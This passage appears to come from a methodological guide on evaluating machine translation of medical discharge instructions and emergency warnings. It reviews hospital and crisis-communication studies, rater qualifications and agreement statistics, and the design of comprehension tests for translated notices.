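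Martos and colleagues set this margin at 0.2 points on the five-point scale, together with the hospital's language staff. They calculated that 148 sections would be enough to detect a difference that large. For each scale, they estimated the professionals' lead over the machine and its 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data. The machine is non-inferior if the whole interval lies below 0.2.

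| Spanish | Professionals' lead | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 | Inferior |
| Adequacy | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.19 | Non-inferior |
| Meaning | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Severity | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 | Non-inferior |

For meaning, the machine scored an estimated 0.08 points lower, with an interval from 0.04 points better to 0.20 points worse. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the study can't rule out a gap as large as the 0.20-point margin. For adequacy, the estimate is also 0.08 points lower, but the study does rule out a gap that large because the interval extends only to 0.19 points worse.

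Martos and colleagues treated any interval that reached the margin as evidence of inferiority, and they describe the Spanish machine translations as inferior in meaning. This goes too far, because an interval that spans the margin leaves open whether the translations are inferior, and a larger study could have settled the question either way. For Spanish, only the fluency interval lies entirely above the margin of 0.2. In the other three languages every interval does, and the closest to the margin is Chinese adequacy, at 0.34 to 0.64.

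The margin also applies to an average, which can hide a few harmful errors. Suppose the machine had matched the professionals in 145 sections and scored 1 ("harms patient") in the other three, where the professionals scored 5. The average difference in severity would be 0.08, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.17, and the machine would count as non-inferior. With four such sections it would fail. An agency that reads "non-inferior" in a report should therefore also look for the number of harmful errors, which Martos and colleagues provide.

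### Google Translate in 2019

Much of the later hospital research builds on *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* by Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019). They used Google Translate, after its major 2017 update, to translate 100 emergency-department discharge instructions containing 647 sentences. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Errors that could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. Mehandru and colleagues cite the 8% figure in their study of physicians.

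One instruction told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In American medical English, to "hold" a medicine means to stop taking it. The Spanish translation told the patient to keep the medicine and the Chinese translation told them to keep taking it. The raters considered both errors life-threatening. Sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes in the English had 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages, so proofreading the source text is an easy precaution.

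The clinicians rated English back-translations of these sentences, made by bilingual translators, rather than the Spanish or Chinese output itself. A second translator checked the back-translations that looked wrong, which removed false alarms. Nobody rechecked those that looked right, so the study may have missed errors that the back-translators had unconsciously repaired. The true rates for that system could have been higher than 2% and 8%.

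### Language models in hospital studies

In 2025, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues from the same group tested newer systems in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, comparing ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency-department instructions translated into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both translated at least 90% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* reports accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the instructions contained a potentially harmful error.

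This result is hard to reconcile with the Seattle result, where 88% of the machine-translated Chinese instructions had a clinically impactful error. The systems differ, but Google Translate also stayed within the 6%, and it is the same kind of system as Azure AI Translator. Much of the gap probably comes from the raters and from what they counted as harm. Seattle used a low threshold, which included anything that could delay care. The two percentages can't both be the risk of a machine-translated Chinese discharge instruction, so an agency that quotes either one should include its definition of harm.

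The best scores come from a Boston study, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026). After refining their prompt on smaller batches, the team used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, to translate 100 randomly chosen instructions that doctors had written in the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters rated the translations on five scales, and the averages ranged from 4.8 to 5.0. Only one translation received a score as low as 3, from one rater, who objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". On review, the team decided that this was an accepted term.

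These scores are higher than those of the professional translators in Seattle, whose Spanish translations averaged 4.20 for fluency, but they don't show that Claude is better than a professional translator. The Boston study had no human translations for comparison, so the raters knew they were judging a machine, and we don't know how they would have scored human translations. With almost every score a 5, the scale also can't distinguish a good translation from an excellent one. The result is still encouraging for Spanish, because four qualified raters found nothing dangerous in the translations, even though the originals were free-form notes with typing errors and odd abbreviations.

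Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested less common languages in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. In September 2024 they used the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four short instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. A professional medical translator for each language rated the output without knowing which system had produced it. Averaged over the four scales and three languages, ChatGPT-4 scored 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19.

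Wu and colleagues report five potentially harmful errors each for Copilot and Google Translate, in two Albanian instructions and one Portuguese instruction per system, and none for ChatGPT-4. Many involved abbreviations that the systems had mistranslated or left unexplained. ChatGPT-4 was tested on just 12 translations, of texts no longer than 109 words, so the absence of such errors is weak evidence that it is safe. The Vietnamese rater found no potentially harmful errors from any system, while the Seattle raters found clinically impactful ones in 41% of the Vietnamese sections. The studies again differ in systems, texts and raters, and one rater's judgments of four instructions are too few to resolve the discrepancy.

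These studies broadly agree only on Spanish. Machine translation into Spanish was close to professional quality in Seattle, and the Boston raters judged it nearly flawless. For Chinese and Vietnamese, estimates of how many instructions were harmful range from almost none to most.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The studies published this year tested systems from 2024, and hospital ratings of late-2026 models do not seem to have appeared yet. Current models probably do better, particularly in Chinese and Vietnamese, but any estimate of how much better is a guess until raters check their output.

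### A hospital study without raters

Some researchers use automatic metrics instead of raters. In *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote two fictitious palliative-care summaries, a simple one for patients and a complex one for clinicians. They translated both into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, two open language models and up to three conventional systems. They then measured the overlap with professional translations using BLEU, chrF and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms.

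In Chinese, BLEU scores fell from 0.42–0.52 on the simple summary to 0.24–0.27 on the complex one. The systems may have mistranslated the medical terms or used different but correct ones, and a bilingual clinician could have quickly told which. In Arabic, Google Translate scored higher than GPT-4o on the complex summary (0.68 versus 0.63), but the agency had prepared the reference translation from an AI-assisted draft, which may have favoured systems with similar wording. Li and colleagues present the work as a pilot study and don't claim to show which system is safe.

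### Italian emergency advice

Ratings of emergency messages are much rarer than ratings of discharge instructions. Staiano, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ITALERT*, collected 11 texts from the Italian Civil Protection Department's public campaign on floods, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and other disasters. They translated the texts' 440 segments into English with GPT-4o and Google Translate. Three professional linguists, all native speakers of Italian, marked the errors with HOPE, a simpler framework related to MQM whose penalties double at each level, from 1 point for a minor error to 16 for a critical one. The paper doesn't mention blinding.

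About half the segments had at least one error with either system, but many of the errors were stylistic, such as translating *seminterrati* as "semi-basements". GPT-4o had 30 segments with more than four penalty points and Google Translate had 33, or about 7% of the total.

The paper also gives totals of 611 for GPT-4o and 728 for Google Translate. These are almost certainly penalty points, although the paper calls them numbers of errors. GPT-4o's 200 less serious segments account for 342 of its 611, which leaves 269 for its 30 worst segments, or about nine each. If the totals were numbers of errors, each of those 30 segments would have about nine separate mistakes, which is unlikely. If they are points, Google Translate's worst segments were worse than GPT-4o's, at about 12 points each.

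One Italian message advises people to fit a catch to kitchen cupboards so that the doors don't fly open in an earthquake. Google Translate wrote "use a stopper to open the doors of the furniture", which is close to the opposite. It also translated an evacuation order as an "order to stay away", after which residents should go home and pack a suitcase. Google Translate nevertheless scored higher on BLEU, by 50.67 to 46.29, and the two systems scored about the same on COMET.

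*Translating Under Pressure* (Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, shows how raters react to simplified text. The team trained a small language model, Tower-Plus-2B, to translate Italian crisis-related text into English, then trained a second version to write simpler English, aiming at A2, the second-lowest of the six European levels for language learners. Two translators with experience in crisis communication rated 250 segments from each version, using MQM and a score from 0 to 100.

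| | Standard version | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 16 | 51 |
| Minor or neutral errors | 40 | 162 |
| Average score out of 100 | 95 | 83 |

More than half of the errors in the simplified version were omissions or what the raters called undertranslation, where the English is vaguer than the Italian. Simplifying a text almost inevitably produces such errors. Some are harmless, because dropping a subordinate clause helps a reader in a hurry, but others remove details the reader needed. The raters classed none of these errors as critical, but the test sentences came partly from parliamentary debates and similar sources, so few of them gave instructions.

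The simplified version was also still difficult to read on the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text. It averaged about 45, compared with 30 for the model's output before training. A foreign resident might understand it better than the standard version or might miss something important. Castaldo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether readers could act on the messages.

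### Predicting what a reader will misunderstand

A bilingual expert can point to a wrong word, explain the error and suggest a better word. The expert can find omissions, wrong doses and reversed instructions just by comparing the source and the translation.

The severity score is different because raters have to predict how a patient would understand the sentence and what they would do next. In Seattle, "lethargy" became "excessive sleeping" in a list of reasons to call the doctor, and the raters gave this a 4, for an unclear effect. A parent might well call about a child who sleeps too much, or might be glad that the child is finally resting. The "test tube" error received the worst possible score, but a parent who has learned to feed a child through a nasogastric tube would probably know which tube was meant. The errors were judged by translators who know the language, with help from paediatricians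 who know what delays in care can do, but neither group asked a parent.

Such forecasts can be too pessimistic, as with the badly chosen Chinese verb for "cover" in the earthquake advice. They can also be too optimistic, because the expert, unlike the patient, has read the English.

Experts and users can also disagree about which system is best. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026), eight medical interpreters and 14 Japanese residents of Taiwan judged translations of recorded hospital consultations. The interpreters gave ChatGPT a median of 5 out of 5 for accuracy and UD Talk, a captioning and translation app, a median of 2. The residents' median satisfaction was 5 for UD Talk and 2 for ChatGPT. Satisfaction doesn't establish understanding, because people may be happy with a smooth translation that is wrong. But if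 the residents found ChatGPT's accurate translations hard to follow, the interpreters' scores didn't reveal the problem.

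## Finding qualified raters and measuring their agreement

Differences between raters probably explain part of the disagreement among the hospital studies. An agency that hires its own raters needs to know whom to look for and how to check whether they are catching the errors.

### What a rater has to know

A rater has to read both languages well. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) points out that recruiters can count on native speakers to know the target language well, but not the source language. In the 2019 study, Google Translate mistranslated "hold the kidney medicine". A native Spanish speaker with everyday English might read the phrase as "keep the kidney medicine" and approve the dangerous translation. Subject knowledge would help, since any American nurse knows what "hold" means on a medication list.

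Translation training is harder to verify. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) required English-to-Russian raters to have a degree in linguistics or translation, substantial industry experience and proof of language proficiency. Thirteen candidates passed the next stage, which consisted of an interview and a test in which they corrected translations and checked facts and context. The translation company in *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) reserves its senior grade for people with ten years' experience, a score of 99% in quarterly tests and a certificate from CATTI, China's national translation exam. Agencies should check what a certificate covers, because an interpreter's certificate may cover mainly spoken work.

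Someone with all of these qualifications can still choose a word that many readers don't know. The San Juan forecasters who wrote *tronada* for "thunderstorm" knew the weather and both languages, and their office had been translating for over three decades, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues didn't recognise the word. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that terminologists from LILT, which supplies the Weather Service's translation system, checked references such as the *Diccionario de americanismos* to find out which countries used which terms. The Weather Service then replaced *tronada* with *tormenta eléctrica* or plain *tormenta*. Hiring a full set of raters for every dialect would be expensive, but it is cheap to ask a few people from each community about the 20 or so most important words.

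### Comparing raters on the same texts

The machine translation conference WMT used to rely often on crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) to judge translations into English. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that researchers found crowd workers worse than professional translators at detecting subtle errors, and that WMT came to prefer professionals. Freitag and colleagues reported in 2021 that professionals' ratings were also less noisy.

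*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison of raters. Three groups marked errors in the same 600 English-to-Russian translations: professional linguists, native Russian speakers with advanced English but no translation training, and WMT's annotators. The table gives the share of errors marked by one expert that another person also marked.

| Second person | All errors | Major errors |
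|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 47% | 65% |
| Untrained bilingual, comparing translations | 39% | 56% |
| Untrained bilingual, one translation at a time | 32% | 50% |
| WMT annotator | 12% | 27% |

The WMT annotators' main problem was overlooking errors rather than marking false ones. About 62% of the errors they marked matched an expert's, compared with 44% of those marked by a second expert.

WMT's annotators may simply have been in a hurry. In *Refined Assessment*, which also covers English to Russian, the professional linguists took a median of 6.31 minutes per passage and marked an average of 4.66 errors. Untrained bilinguals took 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34, while WMT's annotators took 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The linguists used a more detailed marking scheme, which may explain some of the difference. But the untrained bilinguals followed nearly the same instructions as the WMT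 annotators and still marked five times as many errors. They also marked almost as many major errors per passage as the linguists (1.68 against 1.74), though, judging by the table, often different ones. For an agency that can't find a professional, a careful bilingual with enough time looks like a much better choice than a rushed annotator. The texts were news, fiction, social media and speech, so it is less clear how well an untrained bilingual would do on a medication list.

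We have less evidence on bilingual specialists. In the Boston study of Claude's Spanish translations, Carreras Tartak and colleagues found that the average scores of the two physicians and the two interpreters never differed by more than 0.1 on a five-point scale. But nearly every translation got top marks, so we don't know whether a physician and an interpreter would catch the same dangerous error.

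Bilingual forecasters know the subject, but they do this work on top of their main job. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that the Weather Service's volunteer translation teams, which began in 2014, were often overwhelmed and had no standard protocol. When LILT's linguists reviewed about 44,000 sentences from the San Juan office's archive, they removed over 9,000 problems such as inconsistent phrasing and outdated terms. Many came from small human errors or changes in the office's preferences, and most were presumably harmless. Still, specialists who rate translations should have an agreed glossary to rate them against.

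### Volunteers in Kenya

For many languages, the only people available are bilingual members of the community. In *More than Tweets*, Cadwell, O’Brien and DeLuca tested ten such people, all speakers of French, Swahili and English, in Nairobi in January 2019. About a third had never worked as translators, another third had done only a few assignments, and the rest considered themselves experienced. None had corrected machine translations before, so they took a short online course.

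Ten participants each translated 14 crisis messages from French into Swahili and corrected machine translations of 14 similar ones. The machine translations came from a system built for the study. Nine participants worked faster when correcting, saving about 18 minutes on average. Two experienced translators then rated a sample on four-point scales. Corrected messages and those translated from scratch both averaged 3.25 for adequacy, while uncorrected machine translations averaged 2.71.

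This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about untrained bilinguals than it seems. The experts saw the work of only four randomly chosen participants, and the paper doesn't report whether those four were novices or experienced translators. The study also mainly tested correcting translations, which is a different task from rating them. The participants' only rating task was to compare the new system with Google Translate. They preferred the new system in 40% of cases and Google Translate in 30%, and saw no difference in the rest, but no experts judged the same comparisons, so the participants' ratings can't be checked against expert ones.

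The uncorrected messages show why a rater needs both languages. One measles warning began with *vipimo*, "measurements", which any Swahili speaker would find odd. In another message, "try to stay calm" became *jaribu kukaa*, which means only "try to stay". A reader who doesn't know French might take that as advice not to leave.

### Shortages, unfinished work and outside help

The supply of qualified raters depends on how many people work between the two languages in question, so even a language with millions of speakers can have very few. Cadwell and colleagues note that French-to-Swahili translators are scarce because most Swahili translators live in Kenya, Tanzania or Uganda, where English is the main international language. The translation company in the GPT-4 benchmark had no junior translators working between Chinese and Hindi, two of the world's largest languages.

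Careful rating is also slow. The passages in *Refined Assessment* averaged about 35 words, so at the linguists' pace one rater would need three hours for a 1,000-word leaflet, and two raters for each of ten languages would need 60 hours in total. The real figure is probably higher, because the linguists rated eight translations of each passage together and had to study the source text only once for all eight. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes but usually wait several days. Neither a translator nor a careful rater is fast enough for a flash-flood warning, so an agency has to do this work in advance, on templates and typical messages.

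Kayano and Sugawara recruited 24 evaluators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to mark errors in translations of Japanese investor reports, but only two completed the task. The pay was £40 for about 270 minutes, or just under £9 an hour. The evaluators were bilingual professionals and had to get through 165 translations, which left less than 100 seconds for each. Kayano and Sugawara suggest using a more specialised platform and setting the pay accordingly.

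Other raters may hand part of the work to a machine. The GPT-4 benchmark reports that human translators now rely heavily on language models or machine translation, and its researchers had to forbid both. A rater who asks ChatGPT to judge a translation that ChatGPT wrote adds little to the check. But a complete ban would also rule out useful help. In *Beyond Prompts*, a system that combines the judgements of three language models marked 82% of the major errors an expert had marked, compared with 65% for another expert, at about a twentieth of the price. Its developers had used the same Russian data to choose its design, so the 82% may be too high, and a small language would be harder. A reasonable compromise is to have raters finish their own marking first, then give them a list of suspected errors from a model that didn't write the translation.

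A vendor that supplies the raters has an interest in what they find. LILT provided the Weather Service with its translation system, professional linguists to improve it, and a score to track its progress. The score for hurricane advisories rose from an estimated 65% to 99%, but it measures how closely the system's suggestions match the edits of people who can see those suggestions, so it rises when an editor accepts a mediocre one. The paper also lists LILT among its authors' affiliations. This doesn't mean the translations are poor, and the Weather Service's own bilingual forecasters did much of the editing, but an agency in this position should pay for at least one rater who doesn't work for the vendor.

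Conflicts of interest don't always distort the result. *Refined Assessment* comes largely from the Russian technology company Yandex and ranks a Yandex system against its competitors. The company's expert raters put that system fifth out of eight, the same place WMT's annotators had given it.

### When 94% agreement is poor agreement

An agency can check whether two raters agree by having them judge the same texts independently. For example, each might flag five of 100 translated sentences as harmful, with only two sentences flagged by both.

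| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harmful** | 2 | 3 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 sentences out of 100, which sounds excellent. But 92 of those are sentences that neither flagged, and two raters who flagged five sentences each at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Both raters would flag the same sentence by chance 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the time, so $p_e$ is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

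Raw agreement can even rise when a rater is careless. If rater B passes all 100 sentences without reading them, the two raters agree on 95% of them, more than before, but kappa drops to 0.

Kappa has its own weakness when errors are rare, because it then depends on very few sentences. If both raters had flagged three of the same sentences instead of two, kappa would have been 0.58. Some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient, which Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) describe in *Be My Cheese?* as less sensitive to how common each rating is. This lower sensitivity is a drawback when looking for critical errors. In the example, the unweighted version of Gwet's coefficient is 0.93, and it would still be 0.89 if the raters had not agreed on any harmful sentence.

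With real ratings too, the choice of agreement measure can make raters look reliable or unreliable. Van Doren and colleagues had five native speakers of each of 15 languages rate how well language models translated the idioms, puns and cultural references in marketing emails. Raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 76%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.45 by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters, and 0.41 by Gwet's coefficient. The two coefficients could also rank languages differently. Hindi scored 0.27 on alpha and 0.64 on Gwet's coefficient, while Afrikaans scored 0.50 and 0.15.

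Correlations can also mislead. Kayano and Sugawara's two evaluators had a correlation of 0.985, but it appears to have been calculated from only five pairs of numbers, the average error scores for the five types of translation. The evaluators ranked the types in nearly the same order, yet one gave the best type an error score of 0.38 and the other gave it 1.03. Each evaluator also sometimes marked a phrase as an error in one translation but not in another.

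For safety messages, the plain counts are more informative than any agreement coefficient. In the example, the raters flagged eight sentences between them, but both flagged only two. Each rater found just 40% of the five sentences the other flagged, which suggests that they missed some harmful sentences. If all eight were correctly flagged and the raters worked independently, there would be about 12 or 13 harmful sentences in total, including four or five that neither rater flagged. This estimate is rough because the counts are small, but the 94% agreement figure gives no indication that any were missed.

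### One rater per text, or several

Even experienced professionals can agree only weakly. Song and colleagues had three translators who regularly mark errors judge each translation, and alpha for which of two translations was better was only 0.22 to 0.36. The researchers had deliberately paired translations of similar quality, which made the task harder than noticing a reversed instruction. One of the Chinese-to-English raters marked far more errors than the others, so Song and colleagues excluded every passage this person had rated, reducing the set from 377 passages to 220. With only one rater per passage, it would have been hard to tell that person's strictness from bad translation.

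Many studies nevertheless use one rater per text, which saves money but gives no measure of agreement. In the Seattle study, one person scored both the machine and the professional version of each section, so the comparison between them is fairly robust, but the error rates depend on how strict the raters were. In *TransEvalnia* (2025), seven professional translators from two vendors checked a language model's evaluations of Japanese translations, with one translator per example. The two experts in Kenya each rated different participants' work.

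A second rater helps mainly by catching errors the first one missed. If each expert finds 65% of the major errors, as in *Beyond Prompts*, and they miss errors independently, two experts together would find 88%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a second expert is more likely to miss the same subtle errors as the first. To get the benefit, an agency has to look into every sentence that either rater flags. If it acted only when both agreed, six of the eight flagged sentences in the example would go out unchanged.

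Someone then has to settle the disagreements. In Boston, any score of 3 or lower required a written explanation and a further review, which cleared the one translation a rater had objected to. In Seattle, the two paediatricians settled the cases that translators were unsure about, discussing any differences until they agreed. This brings in medical knowledge when translators know they need it, but a translator who was confidently wrong would never have consulted the paediatricians. Discussion can also let the more senior person win, so raters should record their own scores first, and any agreement figure should be calculated from those scores.

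*Beyond Prompts* provides an indirect test of whether discussion among raters improves their annotations. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 examples of marked errors and measured how well it then found the errors that experts had marked in other texts. Examples from WMT's annotators made it slightly worse than no examples, and examples marked by a single expert made little difference. The only examples that consistently helped were those that several linguists had discussed and agreed on. The sets of examples came from different texts, which may explain part of the effect.

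### Training, blinding and planted errors

Training is meant to get raters to apply the scale in the same way. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) shows why it is needed. Three people rated 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. Kappa was 0.67 between a linguist and a native-speaking researcher, but only 0.13 for a native speaker without training. This low agreement makes an average of the three scores hard to interpret. The native speaker was not necessarily wrong, and may have found sentences unnatural that the specialists accepted.

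The Seattle translators held a practice round in which they compared scores and discussed the differences. This was cheap and sensible, but they didn't rate the same texts afterwards, so nobody can tell how well it worked. The evidence for changing the task is better. When two translations contained the same error, Song and colleagues' Chinese-to-English raters marked it in both only 27% of the time if they saw one translation at a time, and 68% of the time if they saw the two side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. An agency could therefore have raters compare the machine translation with a second one, even if it plans to publish only the first.

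Blinding protects against favouritism but not carelessness. In *A comparison of translation performance between DeepL and Supertext* (2025), eight professional translators saw each source text beside two translations labelled only A and B, and the researchers randomly chose which system was A for each text. Raters hired by a vendor should also work blind, with some human translations mixed in.

The most direct way to test a rater's care is to plant errors. Before sending out a batch, the agency has a trusted translator remove a "not", change a dose or weaken "must" to "should" in a few sentences, then counts how many of these errors the rater catches. Neither the Seattle nor the Boston paper mentions doing this, although it would have been more informative than an agreement score, since two raters can agree perfectly because both missed the same error. The test needs a fair number of errors,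 because a rater who catches all ten could still have a true detection rate as low as 69%. The errors should also be scattered through ordinary text, because people look harder when errors are frequent. The agency needs a list of every change so that it can keep the planted errors out of the published warning.

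## Comprehension tests with target-language readers

A comprehension test shows how residents themselves understand a translated warning. A bilingual rater can only predict whether they will understand it, and in AskQE a language model answers the questions.

### Forms of test

| Form | Example for the boil-water notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "How long should you boil the water?", with four times to choose from | Readers can guess |
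| Open question | The same question with a blank space | Someone who reads the language has to mark the answers |
| Gap-filling | "Boil water for one ____ before use" | Each gap covers only one word |
| Recall | "Tell me in your own words what the notice asks you to do" | A reader may understand an instruction and forget to mention it |
| Cognitive interview | "What does 'until further notice' mean to you here?" | It is slow, and the interviewer can lead the reader |
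| Action in a scenario | "Your child asks for a glass of water. What do you do?" | People may act differently in a real emergency |

Open questions take longer to mark than multiple-choice ones, but they can reveal misunderstandings that nobody expected. They also give fewer hints, but a reader who is asked how long to boil the water still learns that it needs boiling. Asking readers to recall the message avoids this. Doctors and nurses use a version of recall called teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions and the clinician corrects any mistakes. In a translation test, the interviewer corrects nothing and notes what the reader left out or changed. A cognitive interview is better for finding out why readers have trouble with a sentence, because the interviewer can ask about one phrase at a time.

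Gap-filling is the cheapest form of comprehension test, because a program can both set and mark it. The reader uses the machine translation to fill in words missing from a human translation of the same text. *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (Forcada, Scarton and colleagues, 2018) compared gap-filling with open questions on 36 German texts, which four systems had translated into English in December 2015. Readers filled 58% of the gaps correctly with a machine translation and 19% without one. On the open questions, they earned 59% to 75% of the marks with machine translations, depending on the system, and 81% with professional ones. The same system came last on both tests, but gap-filling scores varied so much between readers that they barely distinguished the other three.

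Gap-filling is a poor choice for warnings. It requires a trustworthy human translation, and an agency that had one would publish it instead of the machine translation. The program also never removed very common words, and "not" is on most lists of such words, so the test would skip the most important word in the boil-water notice.

### Three sound questions and a bad one

These questions would work for the boil-water notice, which reads "Do not drink the tap water until further notice. Boil water for one minute before use."

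1. "Your child asks for a glass of water. What do you do?" (a) Fill the glass from the tap. (b) Boil tap water for one minute, let it cool and fill the glass. (c) Let the tap run for one minute, then fill the glass. (d) Not sure.
2. "How long do you have to boil the water?" (The reader writes the answer.)
3. "It is the next morning and you have heard nothing more. Can you drink water straight from the tap? Why, or why not?"

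The first question can expose a missing "not", and readers who picked up only "water" and "one minute" should tend to choose its third answer. The second question checks the number. It has to come after the first, on a new page, because it reveals that the water needs boiling. The third checks "until further notice". If the translation had "for today" instead, many readers would answer yes.

Trying out the first question might also expose a flaw in the English notice. It never says that boiled tap water is safe to drink, so a cautious parent may answer "give bottled water". If English speakers give that answer too, the agency should rewrite the source text.

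A bad question would be "What should you do with tap water that could make you ill?", with the answers "drink it", "boil it" and "give it to a baby". Anyone can answer this without seeing the notice. If the translation had dropped the word "not", its readers would still answer correctly, and the agency would publish a dangerous text.

### Guessing and prior knowledge

Even professional exams contain questions that can be answered without the passage. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained a language model to answer questions from English exams for Chinese students without seeing the passages. It got 57% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Three graduate students, also without the passages, averaged 92% on the 100 questions the model was most confident about and 32% on the 100 it was least confident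 about. The wrong answers were often too easy to rule out, such as "David" for the name of a girl's sister.

Liusie and colleagues measure the problem by the effective number of options,

$$N = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $i$ without the passage. An agency could use the share of people who choose each answer without having seen the notice. If 90% of them chose "boil it" and 5% chose each of the others, $H$ would be 0.57 and $N$ about 1.5, so the three answers would amount to one and a half. In practice it is enough to give the questions to a dozen people who haven't read the notice. *Readability Research* (2021) likewise describes dropping any question that pilot readers can answer without the text.

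The standard correction for guessing assumes that readers who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options. If 70% of readers choose the right answer out of four, an estimated 60% knew it, since (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. But people rarely guess evenly, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A "not sure" option is more useful because it reduces guessing and separates readers who would probably ask a neighbour from those who would act on a mistake.

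Residents will use prior knowledge and common sense in a real emergency, as they do in the test, and this will protect some of them from a bad translation. A high score can therefore mean that readers are fairly safe even if the translation is poor. To find out how much the translation contributed, the agency needs a second group that answers the same questions without reading it.

### Floor and ceiling effects

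A question can't show which text is better if it is so easy that nearly everyone gets it right whichever text they read (a ceiling effect), or so hard that nearly everyone gets it wrong (a floor effect). *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two studies, neither of them about translation. In both, readers understood the AI-written letter better than the traditional one, except on the date of the follow-up appointment. Both letters stated the date plainly, and the researchers attributed the lack of a difference to a ceiling effect.

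An average over several questions can hide both problems. Workers in *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* scored an average of 66.6% on 22 signs, just under the 67% that an international standard requires of a safety symbol. Scores for individual signs ranged from 22.5% to 98.6%, and only five signs reached the 85% that the American standard requires. These standards apply to each sign separately, and an agency should judge each instruction in a warning the same way.

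### Translating the test

The questions need translating as well, and a mistake in them can make a good translation of the notice look bad. Using one system to translate both the notice and the questions can also hide a bad translation. Suppose both use *agua de la canilla* for tap water. A Mexican reader could copy the phrase into an answer without knowing what it means. It is safer to have one person write the questions in the target language, a second person check them, and a few readers try them out.

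As a further check, researchers can test a group that reads a professional translation. In the German study, these readers earned 81% of the marks, so the questions were answerable. If they had also done badly, the questions or the source text could have been at fault, or the text could have been unsuited to its readers.

### The myeloma booklet

The largest study to compare machine and professional translation by testing the intended kind of reader had this problem. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) recruited speakers of Bengali or Sylheti in London who preferred to get medical information in those languages. The researchers asked the participants, who were healthy, to imagine supporting a friend or relative with myeloma, a blood cancer that treatment can control but not usually cure.

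Participants read a Bengali version of a booklet by the charity Myeloma UK. They were randomly assigned either a professional translation or an unedited one from Google Translate. The trial ran in April and May 2025, but the paper gives no date for the translation. The main test was whether readers understood the aim of treatment. To pass, they had to answer two questions correctly: what the main goal of the treatment is, and whether it is true or false that the medicines can cure the disease completely. Of the 123 participants, 121 answered at least some of the questions.

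Independent assessors also marked both translations without knowing which was which, using the criteria for a professional translation diploma.

| | Google Translate (61 readers) | Professional (60 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors' mark out of 100 | 51 (fail) | 73 (pass) |
| Errors that completely changed the meaning or made the text unusable | 11 | 1 |
| Other accuracy problems | 19 | 4 |
| Readers right about the main goal | 25% | 23% |
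| Readers right that the medicines do not cure | 39% | 48% |
| Readers right about both | 16.4% | 15.0% |

After adjusting for age, education, English and other differences, Hibbs and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for understanding of 0.99 (95% interval 0.33 to 2.99), where 1 means equal odds in both groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in total comprehension scores, confidence about explaining myeloma to a relative, or how clear they found the language.

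### Why equal scores do not show equal quality

An odds ratio near 1 does not by itself show that Google Translate worked well, because two groups given no information would also have produced one.

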